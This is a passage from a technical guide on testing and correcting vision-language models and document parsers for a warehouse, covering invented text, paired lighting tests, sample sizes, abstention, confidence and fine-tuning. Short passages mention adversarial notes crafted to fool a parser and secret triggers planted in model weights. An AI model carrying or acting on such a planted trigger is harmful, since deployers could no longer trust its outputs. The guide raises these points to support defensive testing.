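Parsers sometimes return text that is not on the page. Li and colleagues show that even Gemini 3 Pro, the most robust model they tested on photographed documents, invented text for some of them. They also found that PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 repeated passages of an Arabic document and that another parser, dots.mocr, returned Chinese for a page in Vietnamese. These examples show that recent models have this problem, but not how often it occurs.

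Edit distance can't show how often a parser invents text, because it combines invented text with misread and missing text. It can even favour invention. Suppose glare hides 40 of the 1,000 characters on a page. If a parser leaves a gap, correcting its output takes 40 insertions, an edit distance of 0.04. If it fills the gap with 40 invented characters, correcting them takes at most 40 substitutions, and fewer if some of the guesses are right. Inventing text therefore scores at least as well as leaving a gap, although the gap is far safer for the warehouse because somebody can see that a line is incomplete.

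Asking a second model to look for such errors may not help much. Cai and colleagues tested whether Qwen3-VL-235B, a large general model, could check parsing results against the original pictures without special training. Its recall stayed below 40%, so it presumably missed most of the errors. They instead trained a smaller model to compare the original with a picture made from the parser's output.

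Agreement between parsers is also weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems. Xiaomi's developers accepted training labels when several parsers agreed closely, but they warn that different models can share the same error. Parsers trained on one another's output are probably more likely to share errors.

### One wrong digit

Suppose the warehouse's parser reads a quantity of 10 as 70 on a delivery note with 1,000 characters, so the stock system lists 60 items that never arrived. That single substitution gives an edit distance of only 0.001, or a text score of 99.9. If the benchmark scores the quantity as part of a table with 20 rows and 4 columns, the tree has 101 nodes (80 cells, 20 rows and the table itself). Even if the whole cell counts as wrong, the table similarity is still about 99.

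Small error rates also add up over a page. If each important digit is wrong with probability e, independently of the others, a note with k such digits is entirely correct with probability

(1 − e)^k.

A note with 20 lines, each with an eight-digit article number and a two-digit quantity, has 200 important digits. If the parser reads 99.9% of digits correctly, the probability that it reads all 200 correctly is 0.999^200, or about 82%, so nearly one note in five would contain at least one error.

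The warehouse wants article numbers and quantities to be right on at least 99 of every 100 notes. By this formula, the parser could misread at most about one digit in 20,000. Errors tend to cluster on the worst photographs, so the same digit error rate would cause mistakes on fewer notes than the formula predicts. The warehouse can instead count the notes on which every article number and quantity is correct.

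## Testing a model through its inputs and outputs alone

Black-box access to a model, without its weights, is enough to test for the failures described so far. The warehouse has this access to both its hosted image service and its downloaded parser.

### Planning the test

The procedure has six steps:

1. Write down the operating conditions, such as notes that staff photograph indoors, upright, with their current phones.
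2. List the factors that vary within those conditions, such as the light, the creases, the surface under the note and the phone. Divide each factor into a few ranges.
3. Photograph the same items in each range, changing one factor at a time. This is a *paired test*, like the comparison of document parsers on the same pages under five conditions. Some models answer the same picture differently from one run to the next, so submit some pictures twice as a check.
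4. Have people write down the right answers before they see the model's.
5. Score each condition separately.
6. Test combinations of factors.

Real photographs are worth the trouble, since document parsers lose far more accuracy on real recaptures than on simulated ones.

For the second step, *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) suggests dividing the inputs into groups until the model is equally likely to fail on every input in a group. Wiesbrock admits that hardly anyone could do this completely, but a rough division is better than none.

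A model's overall score depends on the mix of test images. Wiesbrock describes two testers who measure 94% and 86% for the same classifier of cats and dogs, because one used mostly cats and the other mostly dogs. If they had weighted their results by the real shares of cats and dogs in Germany, they would both have measured 90.7%.

The warehouse can therefore take extra pictures in rare conditions, as long as it weights them correctly afterwards. If 2% of parcels arrive at dusk, a random sample of 1,000 contains only about 20 of them, which is too few for a reliable measurement. The share of notes that meet two conditions depends on whether the conditions are related. If 20% of notes arrive at dusk and 10% are badly creased, then 2% are both, provided the two are unrelated. If evening drivers are the ones who crease the notes, as many as 10% could be both.

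### Comparing the same items in two kinds of light

Suppose staff photograph 500 different parcels in daylight and again in dim light, with these results from the image service:

| | Right in dim light | Wrong in dim light |
|---|---|---|
| Right in daylight | 410 | 40 |
| Wrong in daylight | 10 | 40 |

Accuracy falls from 90% to 84%. The 450 parcels with the same result in both lights cancel out, so the fall depends only on the b = 40 that went from right to wrong and the c = 10 that went from wrong to right. With n parcels, the fall and its 95% interval are

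(b − c)/n ± 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

The measured fall is 6 points, give or take 2.7, so the true fall is probably between 3.3 and 8.7 points. If staff had photographed 500 parcels in daylight and a different 500 in dim light, the margin would have been about 4.2 points. Reducing it to 2.7 would have taken nearly 1,200 parcels in each light.

A test report should give both b and c, because the same net fall can have different margins of error. A fall of 6 points could also come from 130 losses and 100 gains, and the margin of error would then be 5.9 points, just small enough to rule out no change.

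### Combining factors

*An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Choi and colleagues, 2025) compared 26 ways of building image classifiers on 168 pairs of training and test sets. Accuracy usually fell more when the test data differed from the training data in several ways at once than when it differed in only one. But when one of these shifts was much harder than the others, the easier ones tended to add little. Accuracy under the hardest single shift is therefore a useful guide to accuracy under a combination, though there are enough exceptions that some combinations are still worth testing.

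Testing every combination of conditions is rarely practical. Four kinds of light, four degrees of creasing, five surfaces and three phones make 240 combinations, but 20 well-chosen ones can include every *pair* of values, such as dusk with a patterned surface. This is a good way to find failures, but Wiesbrock warns that it can't estimate how often they occur, because it gives rare and common values similar weight.

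When a model fails on an input with two changes, only one of them may be responsible. To check this, Duan, Lin and Yang (2026), in *VLTest*, give vision-language models four versions of each test: the original, one with a changed picture, one with a changed question, and one with both changes. They attribute a failure on the fourth to the combination only if the model answers the first three correctly and the right answer is the same for all four. The warehouse could do the same with a flat note in good light, the same note in dim light, the note creased in good light, and the creased note in dim light.

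For models that gave scores with their answers, Duan and colleagues found that the two effects simply added up in 83.5% of the joint failures. Each change alone reduced the right answer's scoring lead, and together they reversed it. If a supplier provides confidence scores, a drop in confidence under a single change may be an early warning of such failures, even when the answer is still right.

### Tests that need no right answers

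Writing down the right answers is often the part of a test that takes the most work. *Metamorphic testing* avoids it by comparing a model's answers to related inputs. The simplest version changes something in the input that shouldn't matter and checks that the answer stays the same. DeepTest (Tian et al., 2018) added rain, fog and brightness changes to road pictures and checked whether a driving network's steering angle stayed about the same. CheckList (Ribeiro et al., 2020) applied similar tests to language models, checking, for example, that changing a person's name in a review doesn't change whether the model classifies it as positive.

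These tests are useful where labelled pictures are scarce. *Search-Based Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Models in Autonomous Underwater Robotic Software* (2026) applied them to CLIP and BLIP on underwater pictures. A few changes to a picture were enough to cause errors, and a guided search for harmful changes found more errors than random changes did.

An edit may change the correct answer, so a changed answer isn't always an error. If an edit hides a parcel's dent in shadow, nobody could tell from the picture that the parcel is damaged. Duan and colleagues had another vision-language model check the unexpected answers that followed edits, and it confirmed 81.7% as real failures. In the main experiment, people agreed with 88.8% to 94.6% of those confirmations.

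The more serious problem is that a model can be consistently wrong. Without the right answers, the lighting test above would show that about 50 labels changed, but not that 40 of the changes were for the worse. It would also miss the 40 parcels that the service got wrong both times, if it gave them the same wrong label in each light. A service that labeled every parcel "undamaged" would pass with no changed labels. When there is only one right answer, a changed label proves that the service made at least one error, but a lack of changes doesn't limit how many errors it could have made.

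Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Consistency Has a Computable Blind Spot*, asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B 900 questions about charts and redrew each chart in eight other styles without changing its data. In 97 cases, the answer was wrong but stable across styles, so checking for consistency would not have exposed the error.

Their remedy is to change the data in a way that should change the answer by a known amount. Suppose the right value is a and the model reads it as αa + β, so that α is an error of scale and β a fixed offset. Two edits expose different parts of the error:

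- If the true value doubles, the reading should double too. The new reading is 2αa + β, but twice the old one is 2αa + 2β. The gap is β, so this edit reveals an offset and misses a wrong scale.
- If the true value rises by 10, so should the reading. It rises by 10α instead. The gap is 10(α − 1), so this edit reveals a wrong scale and misses an offset.

Together, the two edits can catch every error of this form except those too small to exceed the tolerance. They miss other errors, such as those of a model that always confuses label A with label B, which will still look consistent after someone swaps the two labels. In the experiment, doubling-type edits exposed 57 of the 64 stable errors they applied to, while label swaps exposed 2 of 31. The whole set of edits caught 53.6% of the 97 stable errors but also flagged 14% of the correct answers.

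The warehouse could print a copy of a delivery note with every quantity raised by 10 and check that each quantity the parser reads also rises by 10. For the image service, staff could photograph an undamaged parcel, crush one corner and photograph it again. If the label doesn't change to "damaged", something is wrong, even if the service's labels are consistent under different lighting.

### Looking for failures nobody thought of

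All of these tests depend on somebody's list of factors. Researchers have built several tools to find groups of errors that the list omits:

- *GH-ESD* (2025) proposes hypotheses about what the failures have in common, uses a vision-language model to tie each one to regions of the pictures, and then checks it statistically.
- *CB-SLICE* (2026) describes errors in terms of concepts that people can name, and can find rare combinations of concepts. It requires training an additional model and draws on what the tested model has learned internally, so it suits downloaded models better than hosted ones.
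- *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision-Language Models using RL* (2026) trains one model to ask another questions it will get wrong. It found 126 failures, compared with 109 for the best alternative, and tested 11 skills that none of the alternatives had tried.

*VisionPsy-Nano* (2026) searches existing labelled errors and also looks for new ones. To find new errors, it samples more pictures from the sources on which the model has failed most often so far, but still samples every source so that it doesn't focus only on the first weakness it finds. Its developers gave it a list of suspected weaknesses to start from. It rewrote every one of them and found kinds of failure that were not on the list, such as gibberish arithmetic.

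The warehouse can do a modest version of this by hand. It can collect a few hundred errors, note everything visible in each picture, and compare how often each feature appears among the errors and among the correct answers. This gives it a list of suspected causes to test on new pictures.

### Why the worst condition looks worse than it is

Suppose the image service is exactly 90% accurate in each of 20 conditions, and the warehouse tests each condition with 100 pictures. Chance alone moves each measured accuracy by about 3 points either way, and the lowest of the 20 will typically be around 84%. The warehouse might then spend money on a lamp for a condition that is no harder than the others.

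A fresh sample corrects this. If staff photograph another 100 parcels in the condition that looked worst, the expected accuracy is 90% again, because the new photographs weren't used to choose that condition. If accuracy stays near 84%, the problem is probably real. Li used new photographs of objects and backgrounds for the same reason. If the warehouse uses the fresh sample to choose a remedy, it needs another sample to test that remedy.

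A lucky sample can also lead testers to approve a condition that should fail. If each test has a 5% chance of passing such a condition, and all 20 conditions should fail, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, advise dividing the permitted chance of error by the number of results that a safety argument relies on. With 20 conditions and a permitted chance of 5% overall, each test may have only a 0.25% chance of wrongly passing a condition.

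### How many error-free trials are enough

If a model fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent, the probability of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To rule out a failure rate of p or more with 95% confidence, n must be large enough to bring this probability down to 5%:

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), or roughly 3/p.

For a failure rate of 1%, this gives 299 trials. For 0.1%, it gives 2,995. Any failures along the way raise the number:

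| Failure rate to rule out | No failures | One failure | Two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 trials | 473 | 628 |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 | about 4,740 | about 6,290 |

The warehouse wants every article number and quantity to be right on at least 99 of every 100 notes. To show this with 95% confidence, it needs at least 299 notes without an error. It should probably plan to test more, because a parser that fails on 0.5% of notes is good enough but has only a 22% chance of parsing 299 notes without an error. The warehouse has to choose the number of notes and the permitted number of failures before testing. If it keeps adding notes until the result looks acceptable, the 95% confidence level no longer holds.

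A deployer that tests 20 conditions and wants at most a 5% chance of wrongly approving any of them needs 597 error-free trials per condition instead of 299.

### Photographs that don't count as separate trials

These calculations assume that the test results are independent. Results from ten photographs of the same creased note aren't independent, because the parser will probably read either all of them correctly or none of them.

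When a test uses m pictures of each item, a standard correction is to divide the total number of pictures by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where ρ measures how alike the results for one item are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With 300 pictures, ten of each note, and ρ = 0.8, the warehouse has the equivalent of about 37 independent trials. If none of them fails, it can rule out only failure rates above about 8%, rather than 1%.

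Patel and Jung show how much a test's result can depend on what is counted as one trial. For networks that detect cars in laser scans, they tested whether a cut-off for rejecting doubtful detections still kept false ones within a limit when conditions changed, for example from clear weather to rain. One of their datasets has 6,019 frames, but the frames are half a second apart and come from only 150 recordings of about 20 seconds each. Of 240 tests, 168 gave a definite answer when they counted each frame as a trial, but only 5 did when they counted each recording as one trial, which is necessary because the frames are not independent.

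For the same reason, a deployer should keep all pictures of one item in the same subset when it divides its data. If it adjusts a setting on one frame and tests it on the next, it is almost testing on the picture it used for the adjustment. Pictures of different items can also be linked. If one person photographed five hundred parcels on one afternoon, results on those pictures may not hold for other photographers or other days.

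### Test sets that a model may have seen

Suppliers train large models on pictures and text from the web, where most public test sets are also available, sometimes with the answers. A model that has learned those answers can score well without being able to do the task. A deployer who can't see the training data can't rule out this problem, which is called *test-set contamination*. It remains even if the deployer prints public test pages and photographs them in poor light. A model that has memorized a page may fill in the parts it can't read, so the test would understate how much poor light reduces accuracy.

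One simple check for memorization is to change a detail on a public page before testing, such as an amount on an invoice. If the model returns the original amount, it has probably memorized the page. If it returns the new amount, that is weaker evidence against memorization, because the model may have memorized other pages or only their general pattern.

Another check for contamination is to make new test items in the same way as the old ones and compare the model's scores. But a lower score on the new items doesn't prove contamination. According to Jeon and colleagues, accuracy fell when Recht and colleagues rebuilt the ImageNet and CIFAR-10 test sets in 2019 by repeating the original collection process, even though no shift in the data was intended. Contamination is a better explanation when one model's score drops much further than the scores of models that matched it on the old items.

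The warehouse can more easily test on its own recent notes. If it downloaded the model's weights last year, the model can't have been trained on a note from this week. If it uses a hosted service, it should check whether the supplier may train on what customers send, and hold back some notes for later tests.

### What a benchmark score predicts

Benchmark scores are still useful for choosing which models to test. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) found that accuracy on the standard ImageNet test reliably predicted accuracy on four shifted datasets. In 2021, Miller and colleagues described the pattern more exactly. When they converted each accuracy to a probit, the point on a standard bell curve with that share of the area to its left, the results for different models lay close to a straight line.

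Suppose the line for some shift is

probit(shifted accuracy) = probit(benchmark accuracy) − 0.8.

A model with 90% accuracy on the benchmark would get about 68% under the shift, and one with 80% would get about 52%. The better model stays ahead, but neither benchmark score is close to the accuracy in use. Finding the 0.8 requires testing several models on labelled pictures from the shifted conditions, so a deployer with one model and a new site doesn't have that line.

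The pattern also has exceptions. The title of a 2022 paper, *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, describes one kind, where "ID" means data like the training data and "OOD" means shifted data. Salaudeen and colleagues, whose argument Li summarises, expect the pattern to hold when a misleading clue, such as sea behind ships, goes with the same labels in both tests. If the shift reverses that link, the models that relied on the clue most may score best on the benchmark and worst on the shifted data. In *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), a model's accuracy on its worst group of inputs in ordinary data also poorly predicted its accuracy on the worst group after a shift.

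Unlabelled pictures from the site might be a better guide to how well a model will work there than a benchmark score. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten methods that use such pictures on 1,444 models and 29 shifted datasets. The table shows how well three of the methods ranked the models, where 1 is the correct order, 0 is no relation to it and −1 is the reverse order.

| Dataset | What changes | Consistency under small edits | Confidence | Agreement between models |
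|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Simulated damage | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| ObjectNet | Unusual viewpoints | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| iWildCam | Camera location | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Waterbirds | Only waterbirds on land | −0.19 | 0.22 | 0.47 |
| CheXpert | Only X-rays of ill women | −0.79 | 0.05 | −0.53 |

The methods did best on simulated damage and worst on groups for which a clue learned in training is misleading. Yu and colleagues suggest that models are overconfident about such groups. For example, a model that has learned to associate blond hair with women will confidently classify a blond man as not blond. Such a model can also be perfectly consistent, so tests without labels can miss its errors. There seems to be no good substitute for a few hundred labelled pictures from the site.

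### Inputs that someone chooses

The failure rates above are averages over the conditions the deployer sampled, so they don't apply to inputs that someone picks to cause a failure. Suppose the parser misreads one note in ten million. A random test of 3,000 notes has about a 0.03% chance of including such a note, and in ordinary use the warehouse might never receive one. But a dishonest driver who knows what such a note looks like can print one every day.

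Searching for harmful inputs, as in the spotlight experiments on robot arms, gives a better idea of what an attacker could do, but a search that finds none may have missed them, particularly if whoever trained the model planted a secret trigger. With 3,000 independent notes and no errors, the warehouse can make a strong claim about the notes its drivers normally bring, but not about a note designed to fool the parser.

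## Correcting failures without the supplier's training data

A deployer that finds a failure can rarely get the training data and fix the problem there. It can still change the input images and decide how to use the outputs, and if it has the weights, it can also change the model. The corrections below are ordered by how much access they need, starting with those that work even when the model is built into a product and its internals are inaccessible.

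### Better pictures

The warehouse can mount a lamp over the loading door, mark on a table where a delivery note should lie, and set the phone app to prompt for another photograph when the first one is poor. The app measures brightness and sharpness before it sends the picture. One common measure of sharpness multiplies each pixel's value by four and subtracts the values of its four neighbours. The results vary widely across crisp print but stay close to zero across a blurred page.

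The photo-quality limits that trigger a retake prompt should be based on the model's errors on test photographs, not on what staff can read. A retake prompt doesn't prevent errors on good photographs, and if it rejects too many usable ones, staff will try to bypass it.

The next step is to normalise the photograph, using software to make it more like the images the model saw in training. The software might apply the orientation tag, crop to the parcel, flatten a curved page or scale the picture to the expected size. For two document parsers, flattening removed most of the error that photography added. But normalising can't restore lost detail, and it can spoil good pictures. Brightening programs did so in mild darkness, and rotation correctors do so at sites where nearly every page is upright.

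### Several copies of one picture

A deployer can also run the model on several slightly altered copies of a picture and combine the answers. If the model gives probabilities, the deployer can average them. *Efficient Test-Time Scaling for Small Vision-Language Models* (2025) averages them for each piece of text in turn, so all the copies contribute to one answer. If the model doesn't give probabilities, the deployer can choose the most common answer.

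Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Risk Control for Vision-Language Model OCR*, use the copies to decide whether to release an answer at all. Their program works on pictures of single words and short pieces of text:

1. It makes four copies of the picture with small shifts, crops or changes of scale, and has the model read all five versions.
2. It discards any reading too long to fit in the picture.
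3. It releases the most common reading if at least three readings remain, at least half of them match exactly, and the others are not too different.
4. Otherwise it passes the picture to a person or another system.

With a small model called LLaVA-Phi3, the program released 89.5% of readings on one test set. Severe errors, which take at least twice as many edits to correct as the true text has characters, fell from 3.37% of all readings to 0.03% of those released. A confidence threshold that released about as many readings reduced severe errors to 1.96%. Producing five readings took 4.5 times as long as producing one.

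However, only 76.69% of the released readings were exactly right. The method is good at stopping runaway text but much worse at catching a single wrong digit, which is the error the warehouse is worried about. If the print makes a 1 look like a 7, it will probably look like a 7 in all five copies.

### Rules that the output must obey

Software can detect errors that break a known rule, such as line items that don't add up to the total or an article number that isn't in the catalogue. Some article numbers include a check digit. In the eight-digit retail code EAN-8, the digits are multiplied by 3, 1, 3, 1 and so on, and the results must add up to a multiple of 10. Misreading one digit changes the sum by d or 3d, where d is the size of the error, from 1 to 9. Neither is a multiple of 10, so the check catches every single-digit error.

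Hemmer, Coustaty and colleagues (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Information Extraction from Transactional Documents*, tested arithmetic rules on receipts. Their best model got every field right on 74% of one set. Of all the receipts, 85% passed the checks, and 83.5% of those were entirely right. Per 100 receipts, that works out as follows:

| | Passed | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Entirely right | 71 | 3 |
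| At least one error | 14 | 12 |

The checks caught slightly fewer than half of the faulty receipts. A rule can't run if the model left out a value it needs, and checking the arithmetic doesn't reveal a misspelt item. Rules can also reject correct readings. Hemmer and colleagues' corrected labels broke a rule on 3.5% of the receipts in one collection and 4.5% in another, sometimes because the shop had added up wrongly.

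A delivery note often has no total to check. The warehouse could compare each quantity with the purchase order, which would flag a 70 where it had ordered 10. The warehouse should send the mismatch to a person, because software that replaced the parser's number with the ordered one would also hide every short delivery.

### Declining to answer

Abstention means declining to use the model's answer and passing the case to a person or another system. The usual method takes a confidence score s(x) for each input x and accepts the answer only if the score reaches a threshold t. Two numbers describe the result:

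coverage = P(s(x) ≥ t)

selective risk = P(the answer is wrong | s(x) ≥ t)

Coverage is the share of cases the model answers, and selective risk is the error rate among them. Suppose the parser misreads 80 of 1,000 notes, and the warehouse has staff check the 200 notes with the lowest confidence scores, which include 50 of the misread ones. Coverage is then 80%, and 30 errors remain in the other 800 notes, so selective risk is 3.75%. Checking 200 notes at random would remove about 16 errors and leave the rate at 8%, so the improvement comes entirely from how well the confidence score ranks the notes. Staff also have to check 150 notes that the parser read correctly.

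A deployer needs to know both a system's selective risk (its error rate on the cases it answers) and its coverage (the share of cases it answers), because almost any system can reach a low selective risk by answering very little. *Adapt or Calibrate?* (2026) cites an experiment on whether objects were present in pictures, in which keeping invented objects below 5% meant declining more than 80% of the claims.

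In *Perception, Layout, and Validation*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked two vision-language models to read fields from invoices and advertising order forms and to state their confidence. The models read 52% to 64% of the fields correctly. When the researchers used stated confidence to decide which fields to accept, and allowed at most 10% of those to be wrong, they could accept only 0.1% to 7.0% of all fields. Asking the same model five times and counting matching answers did no better, because a model often makes the same mistake every time.

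Jin and colleagues then trained a small program to estimate the chance that each field was right from three kinds of evidence:

- whether the print is legible and a separate OCR program reads the same thing
- whether the value sits where that field usually appears on similar past pages
- whether the value passes format and arithmetic rules, and a second model agrees

This accepted 49% to 72% of fields at the same 10% limit, and 28% to 68% at a 5% limit. Position on the page was the most useful evidence. The arithmetic rules added little, because most wrong values looked normal.

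These methods require past documents with known answers, but not the model's weights. They are weakest on forms with new layouts, and a threshold set on last year's documents is not guaranteed to work on photographs from a new phone.

A deployer who has the model's weights can look inside the model for better signs of error. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Yao, Kulshrestha and colleagues (2025) trained small classifiers on a model's internal values to predict whether it had misread text in a picture. The classifiers chose correctly between answering and abstaining 7.6% more often than the best alternative, and the model's middle layers were more informative than its last one.

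### Why confidence can mislead under shift

A classifier usually turns its scores into probabilities with a formula called softmax. For two labels with scores a and b, the probability of the first is

e^a / (e^a + e^b) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a)).

The probabilities depend only on the difference between the two labels' scores. Scores of 6 and 2 give the first label 98%, and so do scores of 1 and −3, even if the lower scores mean that the picture resembles neither label. At best, training makes these probabilities match how often the model is right on pictures like those it was trained on. An unfamiliar background can even raise the probability of a wrong label. The small ship in a dry dock from the background example gets a probability of 83% for "truck".

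A model that generates text can also give a high confidence score to a guess at hidden print, because the guess fits the preceding text. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) adds that high confidence in the characters doesn't mean the model has matched an amount to the right side of the ledger. The warehouse should therefore test confidence on whole lines of a note, with each quantity attached to its article.

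A model's confidence score sometimes gives almost no information about whether its answer is right. In *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026), Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave a confidence of at least 0.9 to all 2,000 of its answers to general questions about pictures, but 55.6% were right, so a threshold of 0.9 would have accepted every error.

Darkness can produce the same result in a model whose confidence is normally useful. In *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, Ferdous (2026) darkened 100 photographs of food. Qwen2-VL-2B's accuracy fell from 99% to 22%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, while its average token probability fell by less than 6 points. Ferdous recommends checking the picture before it reaches the model, as the retake prompt does.

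In a companion study, *Bigger or Cheaper?*, Ferdous (2026) found less discouraging results. Ferdous set a confidence threshold that accepted 90% of clean pictures, then applied the same threshold to degraded ones. Both models below were compressed to 4 bits per weight to fit on a cheap graphics card. Errors are given as shares of all pictures.

| | Clean | Severe low light | Severe glare |
|---|---|---|---|
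| 2B model, answered | 90% | 48% | 65% |
| 2B model, answered wrongly | 2% | 6% | 12% |
| 7B model, answered | 90% | 39% | 44% |
| 7B model, answered wrongly | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The larger model declined to answer on more pictures as the pictures got worse and let no errors through, though no errors in 39 answers is consistent with an error rate of up to about 7%. The smaller model let through six times as many errors under glare as on clean pictures. Compression was partly responsible. It lowered the 2B model's accuracy by only 1.6 points, but the chance that a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one fell from 95% to 80%. A deployer that compresses a model should therefore retest its confidence as well as its accuracy.

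At the same level of darkness, the uncompressed 2B model scored 22% in the first study and 60% in the second. Differences in prompts and scoring may explain the gap, but it is a good reason not to rely on either number.

A model may also abstain more often on some kinds of picture than on others. In *The Margin Knows the Background*, Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026) used the gap between the two highest scores as confidence and set thresholds to accept about 80% of the Waterbirds pictures. For three image encoders, coverage of the worst-served combination of bird and background was 13.3 to 22.0 points below the overall figure. Using the highest score instead cut this shortfall to between 4.0 and 6.2 points but raised the overall error rate by about 2 points. On a second dataset, the same change raised the error rate in the worst surroundings by 5.4 to 6.6 points. No score was best on both datasets,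 so the warehouse would have to compare the scores on its own pictures, measuring coverage and selective risk separately for daylight and dusk.

### A second model

The warehouse could run a second parser and send staff every note on which the two disagree. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025) found in *Consensus Entropy* that different models' correct readings are similar while their wrong ones tend to differ, so disagreement can signal an error. Their system accepts a combined reading when the models agree and sends the rest to a stronger model. It improved text-reading scores by 8.2% while escalating only 7.3% of cases.

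Agreement can't reveal an error that both models make, however. If the models have error rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the probability that both are wrong is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) applies this formula to two models with error rates of 10% and 5%. Both are wrong in 0.5% of cases if their errors are independent, but in 5% of cases if the weaker model also makes every error the better one makes.

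Real models are a long way from independent. Bugaud (2026), in *Hidden Clones*, compared 17 vision-language models on questions about photographs. The correlation between their results averaged 0.67 within a family of related models and 0.53 between families. Together, the 17 carried about as much information as three independent models, and a weighted vote among them was only 0.4 points more accurate than the best one alone. Applied to error rates of 10% and 5%, those correlations give:

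| Correlation | Both wrong, per 1,000 cases |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 5 |
| 0.53 (different families) | 40 |
| 0.67 (same family) | 49 |

Models from different suppliers can make the same mistakes, because they may have learned from the same web pages, use similar designs, or have trained on each other's output. Some inputs, such as a smudged digit, are hard for everyone. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that more accurate language models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. In one set of 71 models answering multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance.

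When both parsers misread a note, the error goes unnoticed only if their readings match. Suppose the 60% figure also held for the warehouse's parsers, and their errors had a correlation of 0.53. Of the 40 notes in 1,000 that both misread, 24 would have matching errors and pass unnoticed. The parsers would disagree on about 86 notes, which staff would check. Using the better parser alone would leave 50 faulty notes, so adding the second would roughly halve that number. That may well be worth the money, but anyone who assumed the parsers' errors were independent would have expected at most five faulty notes to remain.

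Choosing another supplier matters less than it seems, because a second model that differs more from the first may also be less accurate, which can cancel the benefit. Gorbett and colleagues tested pairs of language models that judged whether statements were true. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 but had little effect on how often both accepted a false statement. That rate was 8.9% for mixed pairs, against 9.8% or 8.4% for related pairs, depending on how the researchers read the models' judgments.

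A different design may help more. *Reading or Guessing?* (Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues, 2026) compared five vision-language models with traditional OCR programs on old Greek and Arabic editions. Only the vision-language models repeated passages and switched to the wrong script. When the researchers altered characters on the page, every vision-language model departed further from the printed text than the traditional programs did. A traditional program could therefore be a useful check on invented text, as long as it can read the warehouse's photographs.

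### Adapting the model during use

Test-time adaptation adjusts a model to the pictures it receives in use, without needing correct labels for them. *Advancing Reliable Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models under Visual Variations* (2025) describes two main types for models such as CLIP. One adjusts the numbers that represent the text of each label until the model gives consistent answers to altered copies of a picture. The other stores features of earlier pictures with the labels the model gave them, and compares new pictures with these stored features.

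Many methods reduce the entropy of the model's output probabilities, −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, to make its answers more decisive. For a parcel with probabilities of 0.55 for "undamaged" and 0.45 for "damaged", the entropy is 0.69. Moving the probabilities to 0.90 and 0.10 lowers it to 0.33. This helps if the parcel is undamaged. If it is damaged, the model's answer is still wrong but now has a high probability, so a confidence threshold will no longer catch the error.

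*Local Margin Restoration for Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) identifies this reliance on the top answer as a cause of failure, since distribution shift often makes the top answer wrong. It also describes how errors build up over a stream of pictures, because adaptation can strengthen a model's initial preference for certain labels until they dominate its predictions. At the warehouse, adapting to dark pictures one evening could leave the model labelling nearly everything undamaged the next morning.

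The benefits have also been modest. *The Illusion of Progress?* (2025), a comparison of these methods, found that newer ones improved little on early work and combined poorly with fine-tuning. These methods also make testing harder, because the model's answer to a picture depends on the pictures before it. A deployer using one should probably reset the model at regular intervals and log enough to reproduce any answer.

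### Fine-tuning on site pictures

Fine-tuning is further training on the deployer's own labelled examples. The training program measures the loss on a batch of examples and moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers it:

new weight = old weight − η × (slope of the loss with respect to that weight),

where η sets the size of the step. After many batches, the result is a new set of weights.

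Fine-tuning can be by far the most effective correction. When Hemmer and colleagues fine-tuned Ministral-8B, a language model that works from text extracted by an OCR program, the share of receipts with every field correct rose from 0% to 74%. On a harder collection, it rose from 0% to only 16.9%.

The loss measures performance only on the new examples, so this procedure can weaken abilities that those examples don't require. In Bugaud's comparison, a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B had all its weights fine-tuned on general questions about photographs. It scored 84.8% on such questions but 67.2% on questions that required reading text. Two versions trained with LoRA, which updates far fewer weights, scored 83.6% on the photograph questions and over 82% on the text questions. Other differences in training may have contributed, but a buyer who compared only the photograph scores would have chosen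 the model that was worst at reading text.

LoRA leaves the original weights W unchanged and trains two small matrices, B and A, whose product is added to W. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 128 columns and A has 128 rows, together they contain about 1 million. Training fewer numbers restricts how far the model can move from the original, and removing B and A restores the original exactly.

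*Don't Blind Your VLA* (2025) reports a similar loss in OpenVLA, the robot model that failed under spotlights chosen by a search. OpenVLA was much worse than the vision-language model it was built from at recognising nearly every kind of thing tested, especially traffic signs, arrows and weather symbols. Colour was the exception, probably because robots' training tasks use it.

Whether such a trade is worthwhile depends on the site. Suppose the supplier of the warehouse's image service sells fine-tuning, and training on dusk pictures raises accuracy at dusk from 70% to 90% but lowers it in daylight from 98% to 95%. If a share w of pictures comes from dusk, overall accuracy changes by

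0.20w − 0.03(1 − w),

which is positive only if w is above 13%. Mixing daylight pictures into the training set would probably reduce the loss. Automated Background Swapping is a way to build such a training set when the background is the problem. Fine-tuning a model of unknown origin carries a further risk, since it can activate behaviour that someone planted in the weights.

### Testing the corrected system

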